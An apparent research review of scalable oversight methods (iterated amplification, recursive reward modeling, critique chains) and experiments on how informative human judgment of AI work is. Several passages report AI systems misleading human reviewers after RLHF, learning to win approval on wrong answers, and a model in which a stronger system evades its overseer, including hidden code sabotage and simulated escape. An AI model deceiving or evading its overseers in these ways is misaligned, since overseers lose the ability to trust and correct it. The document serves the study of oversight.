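As the person's share of the work shrinks, their judgments remain just as important because each one affects more of the training. Leike and colleagues say that users should hand over details only once they trust the assistants to handle them competently. They also sketch an argument for the safety of the whole series that resembles a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned with the user's intentions, and each aligned agent helps to train another, then all of them are aligned. The argument works only if reward modeling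 produces aligned agents and the accumulated errors stay within a limit.

### The book summarization study

In the most substantial trial with real people so far, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize entire books, mostly novels. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the purpose as testing alignment techniques that could scale to work people find difficult or slow to evaluate. The study can count as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and also as recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries help people judge the higher-level ones.

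A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (word fragments). The model summarized each passage, then summarized the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book, usually three levels above the passages. Because the program did all the splitting, the study did not test whether people can split tasks well. Human labelers wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. They also compared pairs of the model's summaries, and these comparisons were used to train a reward model.

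Labelers judged the lowest-level summaries against the passages themselves, but they judged higher-level summaries only against the model's summaries from the level below. An appendix to the paper describes this as "using input model summaries as ground truth". If a lower-level summary named the wrong murderer, a higher-level summary that repeated the name would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to consult the book when summaries were confusing or contradictory. However, GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the change would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

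Splitting the work into smaller tasks saved a great deal of time. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. The human's share of the work can also be small. Someone judging the final summary had at most eight shorter summaries to read, together less than 3% of the book's length.

To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human ones. The two labelers were fairly consistent, agreeing nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

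Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step, which labelers judged against their direct input. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. The final summary could be poor even if a labeler was right to approve each step, given the material available. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president.

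Some errors came from splitting the books. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model received only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Small signs of growing love or resentment may also be too minor for any chapter summary, even if they add up to a main theme of the book. Consistent with this explanation, all six nonfiction books were among the eleven with the highest-rated model summaries, although Wu and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence.

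More human feedback from the upper levels did not help. A model trained on only the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. This may be because labelers agreed less when working from less coherent summaries. If so, the model's poor help made their feedback less reliable, which made the model harder to improve. Wu and colleagues could not rule out chance or a programming bug. Extra training at the lowest level, where labelers had the actual text, generally improved the ratings of summaries one level up.

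Newer models write much better summaries and can process a whole novel at once, so these ratings are weak evidence about current systems. But it still matters that labelers at the upper levels judged the model's work against the model's own earlier work.

### Trials with people in 2025 and 2026

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks, evidently not counting the book study. Researchers have since tested parts of the procedures with people.

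*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has people judge critiques of an answer, critiques of those critiques, and so on, in experiments with human and AI critics. It reports that this helps and suggests that each level shifts attention from details to more abstract principles. Leike and colleagues expected the person's role to change in the same way.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds out what a user wants by breaking a request for a website into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks options, or replies "don't know" or "don't care", and the answers shape the later questions. The resulting specifications satisfied up to 54% more of the users' requirements than those from free-form conversation. The 54% gain came from the model that did worst in free-form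 conversation. That model's specifications improved by only about 19% over those from a standard coding tool that asked no questions. Most of the users were simulated by another AI model, so the study is better evidence about the design of the questions than about human judgment.

Two larger trials used real participants but reversed the roles in amplification. A model split the questions and combined the answers, while people answered some of the parts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited over 420 people for the whole project. They tried this arrangement on 191 questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model answered the parts and requested human help with those where its confidence was low. Compared with that of people working alone, accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on fact-checking, 25 points higher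 on reading comprehension and 18 points higher on a set of expert-level exam questions.

Accuracy at detecting deception did not change. Xu and colleagues think the model split the conversations by topic, so that none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving deceptively. Leike and colleagues warned about this kind of gap. The three deception datasets supplied only about 30 of the questions, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

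Shi and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2026 with a revised version of the method, in which the model also explained how each part related to the overall goal. The full study involved 416 people and 3,957 questions, and the majority answer of three people counted as the human verdict. Human accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it. But on questions the model got wrong when working alone, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers ran the two conditions as separate studies, so the comparison is not a randomized experiment.

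People in this trial also had little splitting, combining or even answering to do. On a test of cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks left. The participants could change the model's answers, but they mostly just reviewed them.

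## How human judgment differs from a labeled source domain

Comparing human judgment to a labeled source domain assumes that both can be trusted, that both lie at the easy end of the chain, that each round is a small step from the last, and that what counts as correct stays the same throughout. All four assumptions hold for the toy tasks in the 2018 amplification experiment. For a task like designing a transit system, each is harder to defend than it is for old portraits, and the last can be false.

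### Labels collected once and judgments made in every round

Source labels exist before the chain begins, and nothing later in the chain changes them. Someone could check all 2,000 labels on the early portraits against school records and correct the mistakes. The theory assumes the labels are true. In their 2022 analysis, Wang and colleagues treat source labels as pseudolabels that come from "a ground-truth labeling function".

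Nobody can check H's work in advance like this, because most of it doesn't exist yet. H responds to X's replies, and X keeps changing. Trusting H therefore means expecting H to respond sensibly to replies that no one has seen.

H′, the model that stands in for H on most questions, must also be trustworthy. It faces its own gradual shift as X changes, but it gets new records from H throughout training, whereas gradual self-training never gets new labels. Wang and colleagues mention a variant that would be a closer match, in which the intermediate domains also get labels.

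A source label is a complete answer, while H's record of a question contains the subquestions, X's replies and a final answer. H can therefore split a question well and still get the answer wrong because of X. A good split can be reused, since halving the number of bells works for 6 bells and for 60, but the label on a portrait from 1920 can't be reused for one from 1970. H can also decline to answer, and in the 2018 experiment H returned a question mark whenever X's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive.

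The ratings in recursive reward modeling look more like labels, since each applies to a single result. But the agent being trained produces those results, so its behavior determines what the person rates.

### The labeled end and the easy end

The labeled portraits are no easier to label than the unlabeled ones. A person could label a photograph from 1970 as easily as one from 1920, and the early ones come first only because they have labels. The same is true of CoverType, another dataset that Wang and colleagues used, where the task is to predict the type of forest at a location. The source domain is the 50,000 locations nearest to water and the target is the 50,000 farthest away, so the locations are ordered by distance from water, not by how hard the forest is to identify.

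In these cases, target labels are missing because collecting them takes time and money, whereas in amplification no one can supply them.

H looks up simple facts and also combines subanswers into answers to the hardest questions. In the task with the bells, combining is trivial, because H only has to feed one answer into the next question. In the transit case, H has to weigh cost against usefulness, and splitting the question further doesn't remove that decision. Human judgment therefore directly affects every level, including those where people are least able to judge.

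Training on easy examples may still help a lot with hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on easy questions, such as high school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. They calculated how much of the benefit of training on hard questions the easy ones provided. For example, if a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 70% after training on hard questions and 66% after training on easy ones, the easy questions provided 80% of the benefit. Across four datasets, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy questions could even be the better choice when hard ones cost more to label or had more wrong labels.

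Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples bring out knowledge that a model already has from pretraining. If so, the models didn't need a series of small steps, and the result may not extend to questions whose answers the model hasn't already learned.

### Measuring the size of a step

In gradual domain adaptation, a step is small if the examples move only a short distance, and theorems use that distance to bound the added error. He et al. define a quantity that they say captures how much the "difficulty" of the learning problem changes. It is the largest amount by which any available classifier's error on the latest domain exceeds its average error on the earlier ones. They show that the distance between domains bounds this quantity too.

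There is no comparable theorem for task difficulty. In the 2018 toy tasks, the number of items was an obvious measure of difficulty. Training began with 8 items and moved toward 64, increasing the number whenever X reached 85% accuracy, and ordinary training on these tasks needed a similar schedule. However, Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy against the answers H produced with X's help, not the true answers. If H combined answers badly and X copied the results accurately, X would still move on to harder questions.

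The difficulty of a realistic task can be measured in many ways. Hase and colleagues note that a question may be hard because only specialists can answer it, it takes a long time to answer, people are unsure of their answers, experts disagree, or the only known method is expensive or unreliable. They used seven measures, including school grade, expert ratings, question length, the number of reasoning steps and how well other models learned the answer. Questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another.

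People and models also find different questions hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six datasets. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty β and each model an ability θ. The chance of a correct answer is

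1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one that is a full unit more able is right 73% of the time.

These estimates had little or no correlation with most human measures of difficulty. The highest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on a set of competition math problems. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures put the questions in the same order. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on one set of math problems and −0.08 on another. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human difficulty ratings and estimates from 35 models on math questions.

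Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than with no training. This supports increasing difficulty in small steps, as long as difficulty is measured for models. A developer who orders tasks by how hard they are for people could take a very large step without noticing.

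Kordi and colleagues' result is less encouraging than Hase and colleagues', and they think that relying on human judgments of difficulty is one reason studies disagree. Both groups tested models much weaker than today's and trained each model directly on answers, whereas in amplification the person and the copies of X may together manage a step that X can't take alone.

### The best number of steps

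Gradual domain adaptation has a best number of intermediate domains for a fixed source and target. When Huang and colleagues tried different intermediate domains for rotated digits, accuracy dropped most when they used none.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found that supervising AI systems can also have a best number of steps. In their model, an overseer called the Guard supervises a stronger system called Houdini, which tries to evade supervision. If the Guard succeeds, that Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for the next, stronger Houdini. The paper presents iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling as methods with the same aim.

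The model uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Each AI system has a general rating for its overall ability, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in a particular game. A role rating is flat for systems too weak to play properly, then rises in a straight line with general ability, then levels off once more ability no longer helps. With n steps, each Guard faces a Houdini that is one nth of the total gap above it. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the n separate chances.

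Suppose a Guard has an 800-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, both role ratings rise point for point with general ability, and the final Houdini is 800 points more able than the first Guard. With a single step, the Guard wins half the time. With two steps of 400 points, each step succeeds 91% of the time, and both succeed 83% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds is highest with five steps, at 88%, and falls to 78% with twenty because even small steps carry some risk.

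If neither side has an advantage when both are equally able, adding steps lowers the chance of success. A gap of 400 points can be bridged 9% of the time in one step, but less than 6% of the time in two. Dividing the gap into smaller steps therefore helps only if the task favors the overseer when both sides are equally able.

In gradual domain adaptation, more unlabeled data reduces part of the error that each step adds, whereas in the oversight model the risk at each step depends only on the game and the players' ratings. Errors also accumulate differently, because a classifier that gets 5% of its pseudolabels wrong passes those mistakes to the next classifier, while each Guard either succeeds completely or makes the whole chain fail. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors grow or shrink.

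The experiments tested language models in four games. In Debate, the Guard judges which of two opposing models is right. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for sabotage hidden in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

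These estimates are weak evidence about human oversight, because all the overseers were language models. The researchers ran only single steps and calculated the results for several steps from lines fitted to the data. The general ratings of their 14 models also spanned only 274 points, so they observed no gap as large as 400. More encouragingly, more capable models judged debates better but were no better at persuading judges.

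In the nested scheme, a newly trusted model replaces the overseer at every step, so the original anchor supervises only the first step. In this respect, the scheme is closer to gradual self-training than to amplification, where H remains part of the team throughout.

### Evidence about a truth or the definition of a goal

The label on a student's portrait is evidence about whether the student was a boy or a girl, a fact that doesn't depend on the label or the person who assigned it. Kumar and colleagues allow the best classifier to differ between domains, so the hairstyles and clothes that distinguish girls from boys may change, but the right answer for each photograph doesn't.

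In amplification, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues describe the goal as "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". They explain that if there were an outside measure of quality, nobody would need a person to split up the question, because an AI could search for whatever best predicted that measure. The model being trained, X, is supposed to learn the goal while learning to achieve it. Taken literally, this account means that the human, H, can't be wrong about the goal, because H's decisions define it.

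On factual questions, H's judgment can be wrong. Suppose the question is how many people rode the city's buses last year. H splits it by route, X supplies a count for each, and H adds them up. If H forgets that people who ride several routes appear in several counts, the total is too high, whatever H thinks of it. The error is the difference between the team's answer and the actual number, and H's judgment is evidence about that number, just as a source label is evidence about a portrait. But X trains on the team's answer, so training would push X toward the inflated total even if X had given the right number.

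On a question of values, such as how much disruption during construction is worth how much saving later, X makes an error if it fails to predict what H would decide. Training can correct only this kind of error. H may also decide differently than they would after more thought, or go against what most residents want. Whether either is an error depends on whose values should count, and on whether those values are first reactions or considered views.

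When two people disagree about the label on a portrait, at least one of them is wrong, but two planners can disagree about how much disruption is acceptable without either being wrong. Replacing one planner with the other halfway through training would change the goal. The goal could also change while the same person remains in charge, because H reads X's replies before deciding, and those replies may change H's view. The premise that the correct answer stays the same would then be false, even if X predicted every decision perfectly.

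Most questions about transit mix facts and values. Suppose design A costs $200 million more than design B but saves riders 2 million hours a year over 20 years. That is $5 per hour saved, ignoring interest. If H thinks an hour of riders' time is worth $8, the team should choose A. But if X wrongly reports a saving of 1 million hours a year, the cost appears to be $10 an hour, and the team chooses B.

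The $8 figure helps define the goal, but choosing B is still a mistake by H's own standard. No one could detect the mistake from the final answer alone, because a team with the right facts would also choose B if H valued an hour at $4. Someone would have to check the estimate of hours separately from the value H puts on an hour.

### People judging how labels extend to new data

*Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020) proposes combining labeled data with human judgment. The username belongs to Paul Christiano, first author on the 2018 amplification paper. The idea is also known as imitative generalization, because a network imitates how people would apply the lessons of old data to new cases.

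The proposal starts with a labeled dataset, D, and a set of new, unlabeled examples, D*. For instance, D could contain forecasting questions from the past few years, whose answers are now known, and D* could contain questions about the coming years. Normally, developers would train a network on D and apply it to D*. But many rules may fit D equally well, and which one the network learns depends on technical details, such as which is easiest for training to find. That rule may not be the one a thoughtful person would choose after studying the same data.

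In this proposal, people judge the possible rules. A candidate, called Z, is a few pages of background material, such as assumptions about the world and methods for projecting trends. People judge how plausible Z is, which gives a number called its prior. They also judge how likely each possible label is for a particular example if Z is true. A computer then searches for the Z with the highest value of

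log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum covers every example x in D and its known label y. The best Z is therefore one that people find plausible and that also fits the known answers. People then apply it to randomly chosen examples from D*, and a network learns from their judgments to label the rest. Because the network trains on examples from D* itself, it doesn't have to work out alone how the old lessons apply to new cases.

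Suppose photographers from 1905 to 1935 happened to use lighter backdrops for girls. A rule based on backdrops might then fit the portraits from those years as well as a rule based on faces. A person would expect the backdrop rule to fail by 1970, and might consider it a thousand times less plausible than the face rule. If both rules fit the labels equally well, the person can use this judgment to choose the face rule.

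A very small difference in how well the rules predict the labels can outweigh the person's judgment, though. With 2,000 labeled portraits, the backdrop rule would be favored if it gave each correct label a probability of 0.904 and the other rule gave it 0.900. The prior matters most when both rules fit the labels equally well, which is also when technical details would otherwise determine which rule a network learns.

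paulfchristiano points out that finding a good Z could be much harder than training a network in the usual way. Someone who has read a few pages of background may also predict less well than someone who has spent years with the data. He suggests using amplification or debate to help people draw on a Z as large as a library. One commenter objected that the helper models might then have to carry over what they had learned from D to D* on their own, which is what the proposal was meant to avoid. He replied that developers should train the helpers on both sets, or train separate helpers for each.

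Another commenter pointed out that a network could give disastrous answers so rarely that none appeared in training. paulfchristiano agreed that the method only ensures good answers on average. In later comments he was less optimistic, because a Z containing everything a network had learned might have to closely resemble the network's weights, which people can't easily read. He wondered whether the proposal was partly "just a reframing of the original problem". *notes on learning the prior*, a later reconstruction, presents the idea as instructive but not as a complete plan for alignment.

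The proposal suits factual questions best, because the labels in D record what actually happened and can provide evidence against a Z that people find plausible. No such record exists for how much disruption a city should accept in return for later savings. Developers could fill D with past planning decisions, but those labels would reflect the planners' values.

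## Whether human judgment stays informative as tasks grow

A person's judgment can become weaker evidence as factual questions get harder. Someone who spots most errors in a bus timetable may spot hardly any in a 20-year ridership forecast, yet approve both just as readily.

### What an approval is worth

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a reviewer approves, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects. Informativeness is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reviewer who never makes a mistake scores 1, and one who approves right and wrong answers at the same rate scores 0. The score is negative if the reviewer approves wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, which can happen when the truth contradicts a popular misconception.

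Suppose two reviewers each see 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The first has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so she approves 90 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Her approval raises the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to about 82% (90 out of 110). The second has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.1, so he approves 95 correct answers and 90 wrong ones. His approval raises the chance only to about 51%. Her informativeness is 0.7 and his is 0.05, although he approves more of the correct answers.

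If an approval earns a model one point during training and a rejection earns nothing, informativeness is the average number of points by which a correct answer outscores a wrong one. With the second reviewer, it would take roughly 100 times as many ratings to show that correct answers score higher. The extra ratings help only if his mistakes are random rather than systematic.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can recognize sound research proposals. With a standard prompt, the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B passed every proposal that experts considered sound, but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt led it to reject 55.6% of the unsound proposals, but it then passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. Its informativeness, measured as the difference between its pass rates for sound and unsound proposals, rose from about 0.05 to 0.30.

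A good reviewer and a poor one can have similar overall accuracy. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, the good reviewer judges 89% of all the answers correctly and the poor one judges 86.5% correctly. As the model improves, a reviewer's overall accuracy depends less on catching its mistakes.

Reviewers' confidence and their agreement with each other don't guarantee that their judgments are informative. A reviewer can be sure of a wrong verdict, and two reviewers who approve everything will always agree, even though their approvals carry no information.

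### How judgments lose information

A person may be unable to follow the work. Correct and incorrect machine code look much the same to someone who can't read it, so their verdict depends on other things, such as how tidy the code looks. Being cautious doesn't help, because a reviewer who rejects 90% of everything they don't understand has a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1, which gives an informativeness of zero.

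A person may also defer to the assistant, often because they don't understand the work, though this can happen even when they could have found the mistake. If they always accept the assistant's verdict, their judgment is no more informative than the assistant's. If the assistant is a copy of the model that produced the answer, both may make the same mistake.

The model may also have learned to win approval. Suppose a reviewer's informativeness is 0.7 on nine-tenths of the cases and −0.5 on the rest. The average is still 0.58, but training rewards the model for finding the cases where the reviewer favors wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that people approved models' wrong answers more often after the models were trained on a stand-in for human approval, although the models had barely improved at the tasks.

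That experiment may overstate the effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the program that assigned rewards in the reading task never saw the story the questions were about. When the researchers fixed this and other problems in one of the three setups, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behavior did not appear. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

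### The case for small steps

The main reply to these worries is that amplification keeps each human step small, however large the task becomes.

Paul Christiano gives a detailed version of this argument in *Universality and security amplification*. He is mainly concerned with what he calls attacks, messages that would make a person stop cooperating honestly, such as a clever argument for sabotage. A group answers a question by splitting it until the remaining questions are too simple to split. If even the simplest attack is more complex than those questions, nobody in the group encounters an attack.

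To define complexity, he imagines picking a question at random. If question Q comes up with probability μ(Q), its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so common questions are simple and rare ones are complex. Half the time, he picks a question by choosing a larger one at random and then taking a random part of it. If every question has N parts, the probability of getting a particular part Q′ is at least

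Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum covers all the larger questions that have Q′ as a part. Suppose N is 16 and the larger questions are all equally likely. Then Q′ is simpler than the question it came from if more than 32 questions lead to it. "How many people ride the number 7 bus?" easily passes this test, because it comes up in many questions about transit. "Is design A better than design B, leaving aside the cost?" may fail, because it repeats most of the original question.

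Christiano says this can't be the right definition and hopes for a better one. He also suggests searching for attacks directly. Ten people writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about 2 million in a year, and he thinks testing 100 million would be easy. He would feel fairly safe assuming that many random questions contain no attack, but not 10³⁰. People also make ordinary mistakes, getting simple questions wrong without anyone attacking them.

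Small mistakes in judging parts can add up. Suppose a transit plan has 20 parts, and reviewers check each part with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.8, making their mistakes independently. If the plan passes only when every part does, a sound plan passes 67% of the time, and a plan with one flawed part fails 86% of the time. Informativeness drops from 0.78 for a single part to about 0.53 for the whole plan. Splitting the plan is still worthwhile if someone judging it all at once would do worse.

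People may also be unable to split a task in the time available. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* asks whether people who don't know the material could together solve a problem from a math textbook if each had 15 minutes.

The other argument for optimism is that judging a criticism may be easier than finding it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* gives the example of a long mathematical proof, which is hard to review from scratch but easier with a critique that identifies the steps that matter. If a critic points out that line 40 divides by zero, the reviewer needs to check only line 40. When the critic finds the real flaws, the reviewer can reject more flawed work, which raises specificity. But a reviewer who can't dismiss bad objections will also reject sound work, which lowers sensitivity.

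### Knowledge that people can't apply piece by piece

People know many things that they can't put into words. Christiano considers a translator who has learned French from many examples and can apply that knowledge only when reading whole sentences. If the procedure gives each person only a few words, nobody can use that knowledge. Christiano credits the example to Wei Dai, who has written critically about his proposals.

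Christiano replies that developers should split tasks anyway and accept that the system will lose some abilities. Its translations would get worse. After enough rounds, it might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. In effect, an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions would replace the original person.

He thinks this may be acceptable if enough copies of that overseer, working together, can still learn whatever they need from outside sources, including human experts. For example, they could study French from books and store what they learned. He leaves open whether they could learn everything they need, and says the group would still be unable to solve some problems that a single person can.

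Losing unspoken knowledge about what people want would be harder to notice than losing the ability to translate, since anyone who speaks both languages can see that a translation is bad. An experienced planner might look at a map of a proposed station and sense that passengers will get lost there. But the same design might pass every check if its evaluation were split into questions about walking distances, the number of signs and the width of the corridors.

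Informativeness could fall sharply even if reviewers judge every part correctly. Suppose half of all bad station designs have a flaw in one part, while the other half are bad only because of how the parts fit together. Reviewers who see only parts would approve every good design, but also half of the bad ones. Their informativeness would be 1 for parts and 0.5 for stations, and checking the parts more carefully wouldn't raise the figure for stations.

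The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the important judgment is of this kind. If most of it is factual knowledge that people could look up, Christiano's reply works fairly well. If the lost knowledge includes how to interpret a request or notice that a plan has missed its purpose, the system would already need that knowledge to learn it safely from others.

### Checking answers with an AI's help

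Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, first reexamined an encouraging 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues. That study found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation for one of the two tasks, a test of factual knowledge. In 399 attempts, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who sent no messages did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

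People may also have sent more messages about questions they found harder, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. The pattern also doesn't appear in the other task, which involved questions about long stories that nobody had time to read in full.

Deferring in this way can make a team look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 75% of two-choice questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20% of them and would guess the rest. If the model is as accurate on the questions the person knows as on the others, the team gets 80% right, compared with 75% for the model alone and 60% for the person alone. Yet the person catches only a fifth of the model's mistakes, all of them on questions they could have answered without it. Once the model knows everything the person knows, a person who defers this way catches none of its mistakes.

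Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments designed to make this strategy less useful. The experiments used two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could be expected to know the answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking freely to GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right for three of the four. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper, people got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterward, significantly less than the 75% they would have gotten by always accepting the model's original answer.

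They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, a specificity of about 0.38. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's correct answers, which gives an informativeness of about 0.2. But in 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Leaving those cases out lowers the informativeness to about 0.12.

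In 40 of the other cases, people had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, though not significantly better overall. It may therefore help to have people consider the alternative answer before they hear much more from the assistant.

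The second experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, and they knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to look into.

The group with the list got 73% of the answers right and the group without it got 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone got 75% right. After up to 16 hours of research each, the participants did no better on average than if they had always agreed with GPT-4.

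The participants' judgments could still have carried information. An accuracy of 74% could come from approving 95% of the correct answers and rejecting 11% of the wrong ones, for an informativeness of 0.06, or from approving 85% and rejecting 41%, for 0.26. Participants moved less strongly toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so they had learned something from its explanation or their own research.

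However, their confidence was not a reliable sign that GPT-4's answer was right. On average, it rose after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several said this was because they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One found a legal question too hard to settle, so they went with the AI's answer because it was usually right.

GPT-4's suggestions were often unhelpful too. On questions it had answered wrongly, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer. An assistant that can't identify its own errors may be unable to direct the person checking its work to them.

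Deference could also explain why people in Shi and colleagues' larger trial were less accurate with the assistant's help on the questions the model got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues used models that are now old, judges who weren't experts, and simple methods. They caution that the results are weak evidence about more elaborate methods. Still, they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who saw only a leading model's preferred answer and its argument.

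### People judging critiques

The experiments on recursive self-critiquing had more encouraging results. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labeling data. In the first part, they worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered the questions directly. Others saw two of those answers with the reasoning behind them, wrote a critique and chose an answer. A third group saw two of those critiques and chose an answer.

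Accuracy rose at each level on all five sets. On high school math, it went from 66% to 83% to 91%, while the time per question hardly changed. Part of the gain came from using more people's work, since a majority vote among critiques that took similar total effort came within about four points on every set.

The second part is closer to the problem of supervising a stronger system. The participants judged the work of two AI models on harder math and English questions, which the models answered better than the participants did. They judged a pair of AI answers, a pair of AI critiques of those answers, or a pair of AI critiques of the critiques.

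| Questions and AI model | People alone | AI alone | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, smaller model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Math, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

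People who judged a pair of AI answers were more accurate than the AI in all four cases, by 1.6 to 7.0 percentage points. They added information even though they were worse than the AI at answering the questions themselves. At the higher levels, they ranged from 8.6 points more accurate than the work they were judging to 1.6 points less accurate.

Each set has 64 questions, so chance could easily move any of these figures by six points. The evidence for going beyond critiques of answers is especially weak, because the last step lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. Confidence barely changed at that step, even on the math questions where accuracy fell by nearly five points.

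Comparing people with the AI judging the same material is a more demanding test. On math, people were 5.5 to 7.0 points more accurate than the AI when judging its answers or critiques. On English, they ranged from 3.9 points worse to 2.3 points better. People can check a step in a calculation themselves, but a judgment about a difficult English passage may depend on language skills the participants lacked.

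The choice of questions also made the task easier. The researchers left out every question that the AI always got right or always got wrong, because its outputs would all have been the same. On the remaining questions, two answers often differed, which warned people that at least one was wrong. But the questions an AI always gets wrong are the ones where it makes systematic errors, and where human judgment is needed most.

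In the paper's tests with AI critics, two smaller models did much better at judging a pair of answers when one of them was right. In those cases, one model chose correctly 42% of the time and the other 56%. When both answers were wrong, they found the right answer 13.6% and 1.1% of the time, respectively. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for people.

### Researchers judging research proposals

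All these experiments used questions with known answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task without known answers. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four of the researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

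Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. For every other combination of confidence level and stage (before or after discussion), agreement was between 42% and 59%.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best AI model matched the labels 60% of the time.

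The 77% measures agreement, since nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. It also applies only to pairs chosen because the difference seemed clear, so the 53% is the better guide for a typical pair.

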